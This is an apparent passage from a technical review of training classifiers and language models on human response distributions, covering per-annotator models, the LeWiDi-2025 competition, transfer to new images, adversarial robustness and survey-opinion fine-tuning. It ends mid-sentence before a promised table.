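Training a complete network for every person takes a lot of computation, and each network learns nothing from the answers of people with similar habits. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, instead trained one network with a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. All the heads use the same representation of the text, a list of 768 numbers from the language model BERT. For a yes-or-no question, a head needs only about 1,500 weights to turn that list into one person's answer.

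During training, the loss for each text is the sum of the losses for the annotators who labeled it. Each answer updates the shared part of the network and only the head of the annotator who gave it. The network can then predict how one of these annotators would label a text they never saw.

The researchers tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 social media posts. Eighteen annotators judged whether posts contained hate speech, with about three judgments per post and 4,800 per annotator. The researchers compared separate heads with a complete network for each annotator and with a multi-label network, whose single output layer has a yes-or-no output for each person.

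| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 minutes |
| Complete network for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| Multi-label network | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 minutes |
| Separate heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

Training a separate head for each annotator worked better than training a complete network for each, and took about a seventh of the time. Each complete network learned only from its own annotator's labels, and some annotators had labeled far fewer posts than others. This is less of a problem for Wei and colleagues' individual models because they start from a group model.

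The 2.5-point gap between separate heads and the multi-label network is harder to explain. A yes-or-no output is equivalent to a softmax over two classes, so the two designs can make the same predictions. The gap must therefore come from how they were trained, such as how the training program weighted the losses.

These results do not show how much it helps to know who is answering. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not score the majority-label model on individual labels, and they acknowledge that 63.2 and 57.3 are scores on different tasks. Measuring the benefit would require comparing a group model with individual models on the same person's answers, as Wei and colleagues did.

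Each annotator's head also needs enough examples from that annotator. Of the 82 annotators in GoEmotions, 29 had fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had fewer than 100. Fear appeared in 1.6 percent of labels on average, so a person with 100 labels would typically have one or two examples. Separate heads beat majority-label training on two of six emotions when trained on all the annotators, and on four of six when trained on only the 53 with more than 1,000 labels. Even then, most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

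Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues estimated group disagreement from the variance of the heads' yes-or-no predictions. This variance correlated more strongly with the annotators' disagreement than the usual estimate, the confidence of a model trained on majority labels. But a simpler network trained to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47, so someone who only wants to know which texts divide people does not need to predict each person's answers.

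Using only yes-or-no predictions also discards how likely each annotator is to answer yes. If every annotator had a 60 percent chance of answering yes, every head would predict yes and the variance would be zero, although 48 percent of pairs of annotators would disagree. Averaging the heads' probabilities would preserve the 60/40 split.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains an output for each group, so people with few labels can benefit from the answers of similar people. This did better than both majority voting and individual-annotator models, and it needed less computation than a separate model for each person. The improvement over individual models suggests that annotators share many of their distinguishing traits with several others, though the individual models may just have had too little data.

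### Individual predictions in LeWiDi-2025

One track of the LeWiDi-2025 competition asked teams to predict the answers of individual annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues compared the entries with a baseline that always predicts the most common label in the training data. The table shows the lowest error on each of the four datasets. For ratings, the error is the average distance between the prediction and the person's answer, as a share of the scale, and for categories it is the share of labels predicted wrongly.

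| Task | Annotators | Answers per annotator | Baseline error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating sarcasm | 872 | about 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Detecting irony | 506 | about 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Rating paraphrases | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Judging what follows from a sentence | 4 | about 480 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The winning team was the only one to do significantly better than the baseline on irony, and it reduced the error by less than 3 points. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators may have made the task difficult. The sarcasm results cast doubt on this, since that dataset had more annotators and fewer answers from each, yet the best system reduced the error by about a third. People's rating habits, such as rarely going above 2, may be easier to learn from a few answers than their sense of irony.

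The very low errors on the last two datasets need careful interpretation because the three leading systems used the annotators' written explanations for their answers. If a system is given a person's explanation for the item it has to predict, it may be able to infer the answer without any other information about the person.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, personalized a large language model without training a new one for each annotator. The team trained the model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then fine-tuned it on each competition dataset. To predict a person's answer, they put as many of that person's earlier answers as possible into the prompt, followed by the new item. Removing these examples greatly reduced performance, whereas demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity did help a smaller model, so demographics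 may help models that cannot fit many of a person's answers in the prompt.

For the competition's other track, which asked for the response distribution, the three best systems predicted each annotator's answer and combined the results. They also took the top three places in that track overall, so modeling individuals did not prevent them from predicting the group well. However, all the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new people.

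### Individual judgments of similarity

*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast between group and individual fine-tuning, though it uses similarity judgments rather than labels. Its eight participants had looked at thousands of photographs while other researchers recorded their brain activity. Each participant also spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones close together.

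The researchers started with DreamSim, a network that predicts how similar people in general find two images. It represents each image by 1,792 numbers. Chong and colleagues kept the network fixed and learned one weight per number for each person:

similarity(i, j) = cos(w ⊙ eᵢ, w ⊙ eⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the representations of the two images, w is the person's list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. A person who pays more attention to color, for example, might get larger weights on numbers related to color. The training loss also penalized weights far from 1, which kept the personal version close to the general one. Training on 80 photographs raised the average correlation with a person's judgments on the other 20 from 0.245 to 0.314, and the correlation improved for all eight people.

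Chong and colleagues then used similarity estimates from either the general or the personal version of DreamSim to fine-tune brain encoders, which are networks that predict a particular person's brain responses to images. They checked how well each encoder matched its person's judgments and, across all 28 pairs of people, whether people with similar judgments had similar encoders.

| Brain encoder | Correlation with the person's judgments | Match with differences between people |
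|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.192 | −0.026 |
| Fine-tuned on general similarity | 0.287 | −0.099 |
| Fine-tuned on personal similarity | 0.377 | 0.508 |

General fine-tuning brought the encoders closer to people's judgments but did not capture how those judgments differed from person to person, because the same general model supplied everyone's similarity estimates. A better average fit therefore does not mean that a model has learned anything about individuals. Personal fine-tuning captured many of the differences after training on only 80 photographs per person.

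Personalization reduced the accuracy of the encoders' predictions of brain activity by 9.2 percent on average, while general fine-tuning reduced it by 7.1 percent. Before personalization, people with similar measured brain responses also had similar encoders, but afterwards that relationship was no longer statistically significant.

With only eight people, the size of the effect is uncertain. The training and test photographs also came from the same session. Someone who happened to sort by color that day would have done so for both sets, but might sort by subject a month later.

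## Transfer to new images

In most of these studies, the validation images came from the same source as the training images. A classifier may do worse on images from another source because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the items it trained on and the items it has to classify. Suppose a network learned "horse" from photographs of horses and now has to classify zebras, with "horse" as the closest of its ten classes. It may choose the wrong class or be too confident in its choice. Even if its confidence matches its accuracy, its uncertainty may differ from people's. For example, it could give "horse" a probability of 60 percent for each zebra and be correct for 60 percent of them, while every person would click "horse".

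Researchers can measure a network's accuracy and confidence on new images with ordinary labels, but they need human responses to those images to test whether its uncertainty still matches people's. Few studies have collected such responses.

### Photographs from other collections

Peterson and colleagues provided the first evidence, using the eight types of network that they trained from random weights on 9,000 CIFAR-10H images. They tested the networks on four sources of photographs, from nearest to farthest:

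- **CIFAR-10:** the 50,000 official training images, which were new to these networks.
- **CIFAR10.1:** two overlapping sets of about 2,000 images that other researchers chose to match the mix of subjects in CIFAR-10.
- **CINIC10:** 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs from equivalent classes.
- **ImageNet-Far:** shrunken ImageNet photographs from looser matches, with ibexes and gazelles as "deer" and zebras as "horse".

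Soft labels improved both accuracy and cross-entropy for every network on every set. The averages for the nearest and farthest sets were:

| Test set | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Peterson and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows as the test images become less like the training images. The accuracy gain doubled on ImageNet-Far, from 1 percentage point to 2, but the networks also made about three times as many errors there. The gain was therefore slightly smaller as a share of the errors (4 percent compared with 6 percent).

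The evidence on confidence is stronger. On ImageNet-Far, the networks trained on hard labels chose the right class half the time, but they scored worse than 2.3, the score for giving all ten classes equal probability. They must have been very confident in many wrong answers. The networks trained on soft labels scored better than 2.3.

All these scores use the official labels, so they don't measure whether the networks' uncertainty matched people's. The ImageNet-Far labels are also partly a convention. They class ibexes and gazelles as deer, but an ibex is a wild goat and a gazelle is an antelope, so people might not all choose "deer" for them.

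The experiment also doesn't show that the benefit requires human responses, because its only comparison was with hard labels. Peterson and colleagues made more comparisons when they fine-tuned networks that had already trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives their cross-entropy against official labels, averaged over the eight networks. The CIFAR10.1 column uses version v4.

| Fine-tuning target | CIFAR-10 images outside the training set | CIFAR10.1 |
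|---|---|---|
| Official hard labels | 0.140 | 0.465 |
| Mixup | 0.138 | 0.425 |
| Class averages | 0.178 | 0.404 |
| Per-image soft labels | 0.159 | 0.395 |
| Sampled answers | 0.154 | 0.379 |

Soft labels slightly raised the loss on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on CIFAR10.1, probably because the networks made more mistakes on the newer images. On CIFAR10.1, mixup, which uses no human responses, gave 57 percent of the improvement from per-image soft labels, and class averages gave 88 percent. Most of the benefit on these new photographs therefore didn't depend on knowing which training images people found ambiguous.

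### Adversarial attacks

Peterson and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned networks with two adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε. The researchers report results for a limit of 4, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the effect of FGSM on networks fine-tuned with official hard labels and with human soft labels:

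| Network | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Change in points | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | 17% | 29% | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
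| ResNext | 25% | 24% | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Average cross-entropy fell from 5.65 to 2.83, while average accuracy rose only from 21 to 25 percent. Under PGD, the loss rose more slowly with soft labels and leveled off sooner, which Peterson and colleagues interpret as a sign that the soft-label networks are much harder to attack. But their accuracy still fell to 1 percent, compared with 0 percent for the hard-label networks.

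A lower loss after an attack may only mean that the network is less confident in its wrong answer. Suppose a two-class network misclassifies an altered image, and the logit of the wrong class is 8 above that of the right class, so the loss is about 8. Halving all the logits reduces the gap to 4 and the loss to about 4, but FGSM would produce the same altered image and the network would give the same wrong answer. Collins and colleagues also used the loss after an FGSM attack to measure robustness, so their measure has the same weakness.

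Research on label smoothing gives another reason for caution. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) found that smoothing generally improved robustness to FGSM and three other attacks. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) then showed that attackers could overcome much of this protection with larger steps, repeated attempts and different starting points. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) attributes such results to gradient masking. Smoothing can flatten the loss around the training images, so the gradient no longer leads an attack to the altered images that would still fool the network.

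These papers studied smoothing without human responses, and nobody seems to have repeated the stronger attacks on networks trained with them. Human responses could in principle help more, because they show which images are ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the images CIFAR-10 classifiers get wrong tend to be ones people are more uncertain about. But PGD, already a stronger attack than FGSM, removed almost all of the advantage in accuracy.

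### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier should also be less certain about images that belong to none of its classes. Out-of-distribution detection tests this by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and ranking them by a score such as the entropy of the network's output. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image ranks as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

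*Same Target, Different Basins* reports this test for networks trained on CIFAR-10H. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and from CIFAR-100. The table shows three of the scores. Maximum probability is the probability the network assigns to its top class, energy depends on the overall size of the logits, and nearest neighbors uses the distance to familiar images in the network's internal representation.

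| Unfamiliar images and score | Soft labels | Label sampling | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, maximum probability | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.855 |
| SVHN, energy | 0.863 | 0.879 | 0.886 |
| SVHN, nearest neighbors | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum probability | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbors | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.805 |

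On SVHN, training on single answers did better than training on soft labels on five of six scores, but only by about 0.02, and the soft-label scores typically varied by about 0.04 between runs. In a paired comparison on CIFAR-100, label sampling did better on all six scores, by less than 0.01 each. The smallest p-value was 0.0186, which is not significant after correcting for six tests (a threshold of about 0.008).

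All the networks in these comparisons were trained on the same human responses, in different forms. None was trained on majority labels, so the comparisons cannot show whether human responses help a classifier recognize unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10H annotators also had no "none of these" button, so no training target represented an image outside the ten classes.

### Different kinds of human likeness

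If a network that matches people's uncertainty also resembled them in other ways, a good score on CIFAR-10H might predict human-like behavior on other images. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, measured several kinds of human likeness in one family of networks, called joint energy-based models. These learn which class an image belongs to and also how likely the image itself is:

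log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the network can use the logits' overall level to represent how typical an image is.

A setting called α balances two training goals. At 0 the network learns only to classify images, and at 1 it learns only which images are likely. The researchers trained networks at 11 values of α and compared them with people on six tests.

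Error consistency measures whether a network and a person get the same images wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if both are right on 80 percent of images, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68 percent by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they are actually both right or both wrong on 80 percent, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is close to the average of 0.39 between two people.

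Shape bias is the share of images that a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in the outline of a cat filled with the skin texture of an elephant. For people, the share is about 96 percent.

| Test | Training images | Most human-like α |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an image matter for recognizing it | ImageNet | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | Synthetic images | 0.5 |
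| Which of two distorted patches is closer to the original | ImageNet | 0.6 |
| Error consistency | ImageNet | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape bias | ImageNet | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Cross-entropy on CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10 | 0.8 |

Chang Ortega and colleagues emphasize that the best setting was never at either end of the range. That alone is weak evidence, because if the best of the 11 settings were random for each test, it would avoid both ends in all six tests about 30 percent of the time. They also report that shape bias kept rising with α, so the middle settings presumably did best because the comparison with people also included accuracy.

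The variation between tests matters more for predicting whether human-like traits occur together. The setting that best matched human uncertainty was not the best for any other test. The researchers used different networks for different image collections, so they never measured fit to CIFAR-10H and shape bias in the same network. None of the networks had been trained on human responses. A direct test would measure error consistency and shape bias before and after fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10H, and compare the changes with those from fine-tuning on hard labels.

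They also use too lenient a benchmark for human uncertainty, treating 0.55 nats, the cross-entropy between two groups of people, as the human limit on CIFAR-10H. The networks that Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned on per-image soft labels scored between 0.26 and 0.35, so 0.55 cannot be the best possible score.

Other measures of human likeness also diverge, so a good score on one is not enough to infer the others. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger data augmentation usually raise a vision transformer's accuracy but reduce its agreement with human perception of distorted images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes coarse similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass, from fine similarity, such as how alike two butterfly species are. It found that the two related differently to how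 easily people could interpret a model's features. Some measures do improve together. *Beginning with You* (2025) describes research in which vision–language models trained to resist adversarial attacks also matched human perceptual judgments better, without any human labels.

### Training on similarity judgments

The best evidence that human uncertainty can carry over to new images comes from similarity judgments. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) starts with THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. Each person saw three objects at a time and chose the odd one out.

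Few of these sets of three had enough answers to calculate a response distribution directly. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate how likely people were to choose each option, and used the estimates as soft labels. They then trained a transformation of an existing network's representations:

x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the list of numbers that represents an image, and W and b are learned. The training loss penalized changes that would distort which images the network already represented as close neighbors. The transformation raised the network's agreement with people's choices from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, against an estimated limit of 66.7 percent.

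This network became the teacher for other vision models. It produced soft labels for 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs, and the student models trained to minimize the KL divergence between those labels and their own predictions. Human judgments about fewer than 2,000 objects therefore influenced training on a much larger collection of images.

For one of their tests, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a dataset of new judgments from 473 people about ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often models chose the same odd one out as most people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

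| Photographs in each set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| One category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

A model can score higher than a person here because it only has to predict the majority's choice. The improvement within single categories is notable because THINGS contains one photograph per object and mainly records coarse differences. An earlier version of the paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), suggests that the student models combined the coarse structure of human judgments from THINGS with fine distinctions that the teacher model already represented.

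The researchers also compared each model's uncertainty with how long people took to answer. For photographs from three different categories, the rank correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before fine-tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. It also rose substantially for the other two kinds of set. The models had not trained on any of these people's responses, so the correlation is evidence that they learned something about human uncertainty that applies beyond the original objects.

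This evidence has limits. Response time is only a rough measure of uncertainty. In variMNIST, for example, its rank correlation with the entropy of people's answers was 0.55. Levels has five answers per set, which would allow a more direct comparison with the distribution of responses, but five answers give a noisy estimate. Levels and the students' training images both came from ImageNet, so the students may have trained on some of the same photographs, though with the teacher's labels rather than human ones. Choosing an odd one out also differs from naming a class, so a model might learn when three objects are hard to compare without learning when a blurry animal could be a cat or a dog.

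### Effects on other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether their fine-tuning improved classification. With only one labeled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also improved for every model on the BREEDS benchmarks, which use different subgroups of each class for training and testing, such as different kinds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. Like the results of Peterson and colleagues, these concern accuracy and don't show whether the models are uncertain about the same photographs as people.

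In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision models on human judgments about which of two images is more similar to a third. The models improved at counting objects, dividing an image into its parts and finding other pictures of the same object. The researchers report that performance was "widely preserved" on other tasks, including some with medical images, which differ greatly from ordinary photographs.

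Fitting a model to human similarity judgments can also make it worse at other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes simple transformations that bring a model closer to human judgments but reduce its performance elsewhere. A method called gLocal avoids this by changing the overall arrangement of the representations while preserving each image's close neighbors. Muttenthaler and colleagues added a penalty to their teacher model's training for the same purpose. Even so, eight of their 40 one-example results did not improve. Chong and colleagues likewise found that personal similarity judgments made brain encoders worse at predicting brain activity.

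A plausible reason is that people emphasize some differences and ignore others when they judge images. If people consider two butterflies almost identical, a model that learns to give them nearly the same representation may lose the details needed to tell the species apart. Preserving each image's close neighbors helps keep those details.

### A test with existing digit datasets

Collins and colleagues trained networks on class-label responses from either CIFAR-10H or their own collection, then scored them against responses from both. This tests whether a match survives a change of participants and question format, but not whether it transfers to images from another dataset, because all the images came from CIFAR-10.

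No one seems to have published a test that compares a classifier trained on one collection of human class labels with separately collected human responses to images from another source. Researchers could run such a test with existing digit datasets, training on Wei and colleagues' variMNIST and testing on the MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST digits from Pavlovic and colleagues' study.

Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one base model, one on the variMNIST response distributions and one on the majority labels for the same images. They could then compare the outputs of all three models with the responses that Pavlovic and colleagues collected. Ambiguous-MNIST would test whether the match with human responses holds for images from a different generator, and the MNIST digits would test whether it holds for real handwriting.

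The researchers would have to train the base model without the MNIST digits used in the test, because it might otherwise learn from their official labels to be certain about them. They would also have to allow for the different question formats, since people chose one digit in variMNIST, but in the other study they judged each digit separately and could reject all ten. The researchers could leave out images that many people rejected and rescale the remaining proportions to sum to 1. Differences in format could still change the overall level of uncertainty, so they should report entropy correlation as well as KL divergence.

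If the version trained on response distributions matched people better than the majority-label version on both sets, it would have learned something about ambiguity that applies beyond variMNIST. If its advantage disappeared on real handwriting, it would probably have learned only what makes generated digits ambiguous. With roughly 2,500 to 3,000 images in each test set, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.02, so even a modest advantage should be detectable. Having six responses per image would limit how high the correlations could be, but equally for all three models.

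A similar test with photographs would require new responses, but they would not be expensive to collect. Fifty answers for each of the 2,000 images in one version of CIFAR10.1 would take 500 sessions of 200 answers. This would cost $750 in wages at the $1.50 per session that Peterson and colleagues paid.

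## Transfer to new questions and tasks

Transfer is easier to test with opinion surveys than with image collections, because survey organizations have already published people's answers to thousands of questions. Researchers can fine-tune a language model on some of these questions, then compare its output with people's answers to others. The new questions may come from the same survey, from another survey or from a different kind of task, such as detecting sarcasm.

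### Language models as classifiers

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To use it as a classifier, researchers write a question followed by lettered answers, and end the text where the letter of the chosen answer should appear. They then apply softmax to only the logits for the answer letters. This gives a distribution over the answers, like an image classifier's distribution over classes.

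In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the World Values Survey. For example, they asked the model how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. In the survey, 15 percent of Andorrans were very interested, 29 percent somewhat, 28 percent not very and 28 percent not at all. These proportions are the soft label, and training reduces the KL divergence between them and the model's probabilities for the four answer options, A, B, C and D. To save computation, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

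### Uncertainty before fine-tuning

Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave 2,998 multiple-choice poll questions to ten models that they had not fine-tuned on survey answers. Several measures of the models' uncertainty, including the entropy over the answer letters, had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the entropy of people's answers for every model. But the models' top answer matched people's top answer on only 27 to 43 percent of the questions, compared with about 27 percent by chance, and their ranking of the answers was close to random.

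Part of this correlation may arise because the poll questions varied in their number of answers. A model that gives all answers equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats with two answers and 1.61 with five, and people's responses also tend to spread out more when they have more options. Even if a model ignored the question, its entropy would therefore correlate positively with that of people's responses. Moore and colleagues do not describe a correction for this.

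The correlations were weaker in a larger study with normalized entropy, which removes the most direct effect of the number of answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models with 1 to 13 billion weights and found generally weak to moderate correlations. The match was clearest on general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered. It was very weak on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something that protects you from the sun at the beach. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally matched human uncertainty less well than the same models without that training.

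The models' internal activations contained more information about human uncertainty than their outputs did. For Gemma 2 9B, a linear regression on the activations predicted the entropy of people's answers with a correlation of about 0.6, while the best measure based on the model's outputs reached 0.32. The comparison gives the activations an advantage, because the researchers fitted the regression to human answers and report the result for the best layer. It still suggests that fine-tuning may partly bring out information that a model already represents.

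### New questions from the same survey

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on the OpinionQA dataset. OpinionQA contains 1,506 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Jo trained on 70 percent of the questions, used 15 percent to choose the training settings, and kept 15 percent (about 226 questions) for the final test.

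Jo measured the fit with the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the answers are. When answers have a natural order, it can be calculated from the cumulative shares:

W(p, q) = Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

Here Pᵢ is the share of people who chose one of the first i answers, and Qᵢ is the model's probability for the same answers. One question asks what priority the government should give to increasing spending on education. About 54 percent of people said "a top priority", 34 percent said "important, but not a top priority", 8 percent said "a lower priority" and 4 percent said "should not be done". Researchers often divide the distance by the length of the answer scale, here three steps, so that it runs from 0 to 1. After this division, a model that gives "a top priority" 100 percent has a distance of 0.21, one that gives every answer 25 percent has 0.29, and one that gives "should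 not be done" 100 percent has 0.79.

Jo compared fine-tuning with two kinds of temperature scaling:

| Method | Questions | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | all | 0.22 |
| One temperature for every question | all | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | all | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | training | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning | test | 0.13 |

The fine-tuned model fitted people's answers to new questions almost as well as their answers to the questions it had trained on. Jo writes that it beat temperature scaling, which is true only when a single temperature is used for all questions. Choosing a temperature for each question gave a better fit, but this requires people's answers to those questions, so it can't be used for new ones.

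The single temperature is the more informative comparison because it changes the model's overall confidence without adding information about any question. It still accounts for 0.05 of the 0.09 improvement, so more than half of the gain from fine-tuning could come from less confident answers. This split is approximate because Jo averaged the temperature results over all the questions but the fine-tuned result over only the test questions.

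The other 0.04 must come from something else, but that doesn't require the model to have learned anything about public opinion. For example, it might have favored the letter A before training and stopped doing so afterwards. A stricter control would ignore each question's wording and predict the average human distribution for questions with the same number of answers.

### Two explanations of transfer

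A fine-tuned model may fit new questions better because it has learned to spread its probability more widely regardless of the question. It may also have learned which questions people disagree on and which answers they split between.

A model can match people's answers to new questions more closely on average just by becoming less confident on all of them, without learning which ones divide people. Suppose people split 95/5 on one new question and 55/45 on another. An untuned model that predicts 99/1 for both has an average distance of 0.24 from people's answers. A model that has only learned to be less confident might predict 75/25 for both, which reduces the average distance to 0.20. A model that has learned what divides people might predict 90/10 and 60/40, with an average distance of 0.05.

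The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | Prediction if the model only hedges | Prediction if it has learned what divides people |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with the untuned model at the best single temperature | no advantage | an advantage remains |
| Measure entropy correlation on new questions | little change | a clear rise |
| Ask questions that nearly everyone answers the same way | too much uncertainty | confident answers |
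| Name the wrong country or group in the prompt | same fit | worse fit |
| Train on response distributions shuffled among the questions | same improvement | most of the improvement disappears |
| Train on a closely related topic | no extra benefit | a larger benefit |

Both can be true of the same model, so experiments have to measure how much each contributes. The shuffled training set would be especially useful for this. If researchers swapped distributions only among questions with the same number of answers, the model could still learn how spread out people's answers usually are, but not which questions divide them.

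### New topics

Jo also tested transfer between eight topics, including politics, religion, gender, COVID-19 and trust in institutions. OpinionQA had too few questions for this, so Jo added others from Pew surveys between 2016 and 2020. Jo fine-tuned a separate model on each topic and tested it on the others. For all but one pair of training and test topics, the fine-tuned model fitted people's answers better than the untuned model did. The largest improvements were from COVID-19 to trust, from politics to trust, and from technology to the culture around it, such as online dating and social media. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related.

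Hedging would also produce these results. If the untuned model is overconfident on every topic, training on any one of them will probably help with the others. In this experiment, Jo compared the topic models only with the untuned model, not with a temperature-matched control. That control would be the untuned model, run on the new topic at the single temperature that works best on the training topic. Only fine-tuning's improvement over that control would count.

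The larger improvements on related topics are better evidence of learning about opinion, but they have another possible cause. Two of the three largest improvements were on questions about trust. The untuned model may have been particularly overconfident on those questions, which would leave more room for improvement whatever the training topic. Comparing different training topics on the same test questions would be more informative. If training on politics improved results on trust questions much more than training on an equally large set of religion questions did, the relationship between politics and trust would be the likely reason.

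### New surveys, groups and countries

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) provides stronger evidence that models learn more than hedging. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on SubPOP, a dataset they built with 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys and separate response distributions for 22 groups of Americans, such as Republicans or people living in the South. They tested the models on a version of OpinionQA with about 500 questions and on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance over all groups, as a range across the four models.

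| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Models before fine-tuning | 0.138–0.173 | 0.160–0.206 |
| Models after fine-tuning | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| Another sample of the same people's answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The first row shows the result of complete hedging. An intermediate temperature might do somewhat better but is unlikely to account for a distance of about 0.10. The fine-tuned models closed roughly half to two thirds of the gap between equal probabilities and the limit set by sampling error. They did about as well on the other organization's questions as on Pew's, so they had not just learned the style of one survey.

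Jo's untuned model, at 0.22, did worse than equal probabilities did in Suh and colleagues' test. The single temperature brought the model to about the level of equal probabilities. This comparison is rough because Jo used more questions and did not divide people into groups.

Some of the new questions were on subjects that the training data also covered. For example, both the training data and OpinionQA include a survey on gender and leadership. Pew also publishes its results online, so the models may have been trained on some of them before fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning would have helped them use published results, which is less impressive than predicting opinion on a question nobody has asked.

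Suh and colleagues also tested the models on groups missing from the training data, such as particular age groups. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, one of the models, closed 43 percent of the gap between the untuned model and the sampling limit for these groups, compared with 47 percent for groups in the training data. A model could improve this much by learning how Americans in general answer, so the researchers checked whether its predictions changed appropriately with the group in the prompt.

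They did this with six levels of education. The more two groups differ in education, the more their answers tend to differ. The fine-tuned model's predictions reproduced this pattern, although its training data included only two of the six levels. The untuned model's predictions did not reproduce it. General hedging could not produce this pattern, because it would affect the predictions for every group in the same way.

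Cao and colleagues measured the same kind of knowledge by putting the wrong country in the prompt. They trained on 46 countries and tested on others, as well as on new questions. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better. These are the averages over all five test sets:

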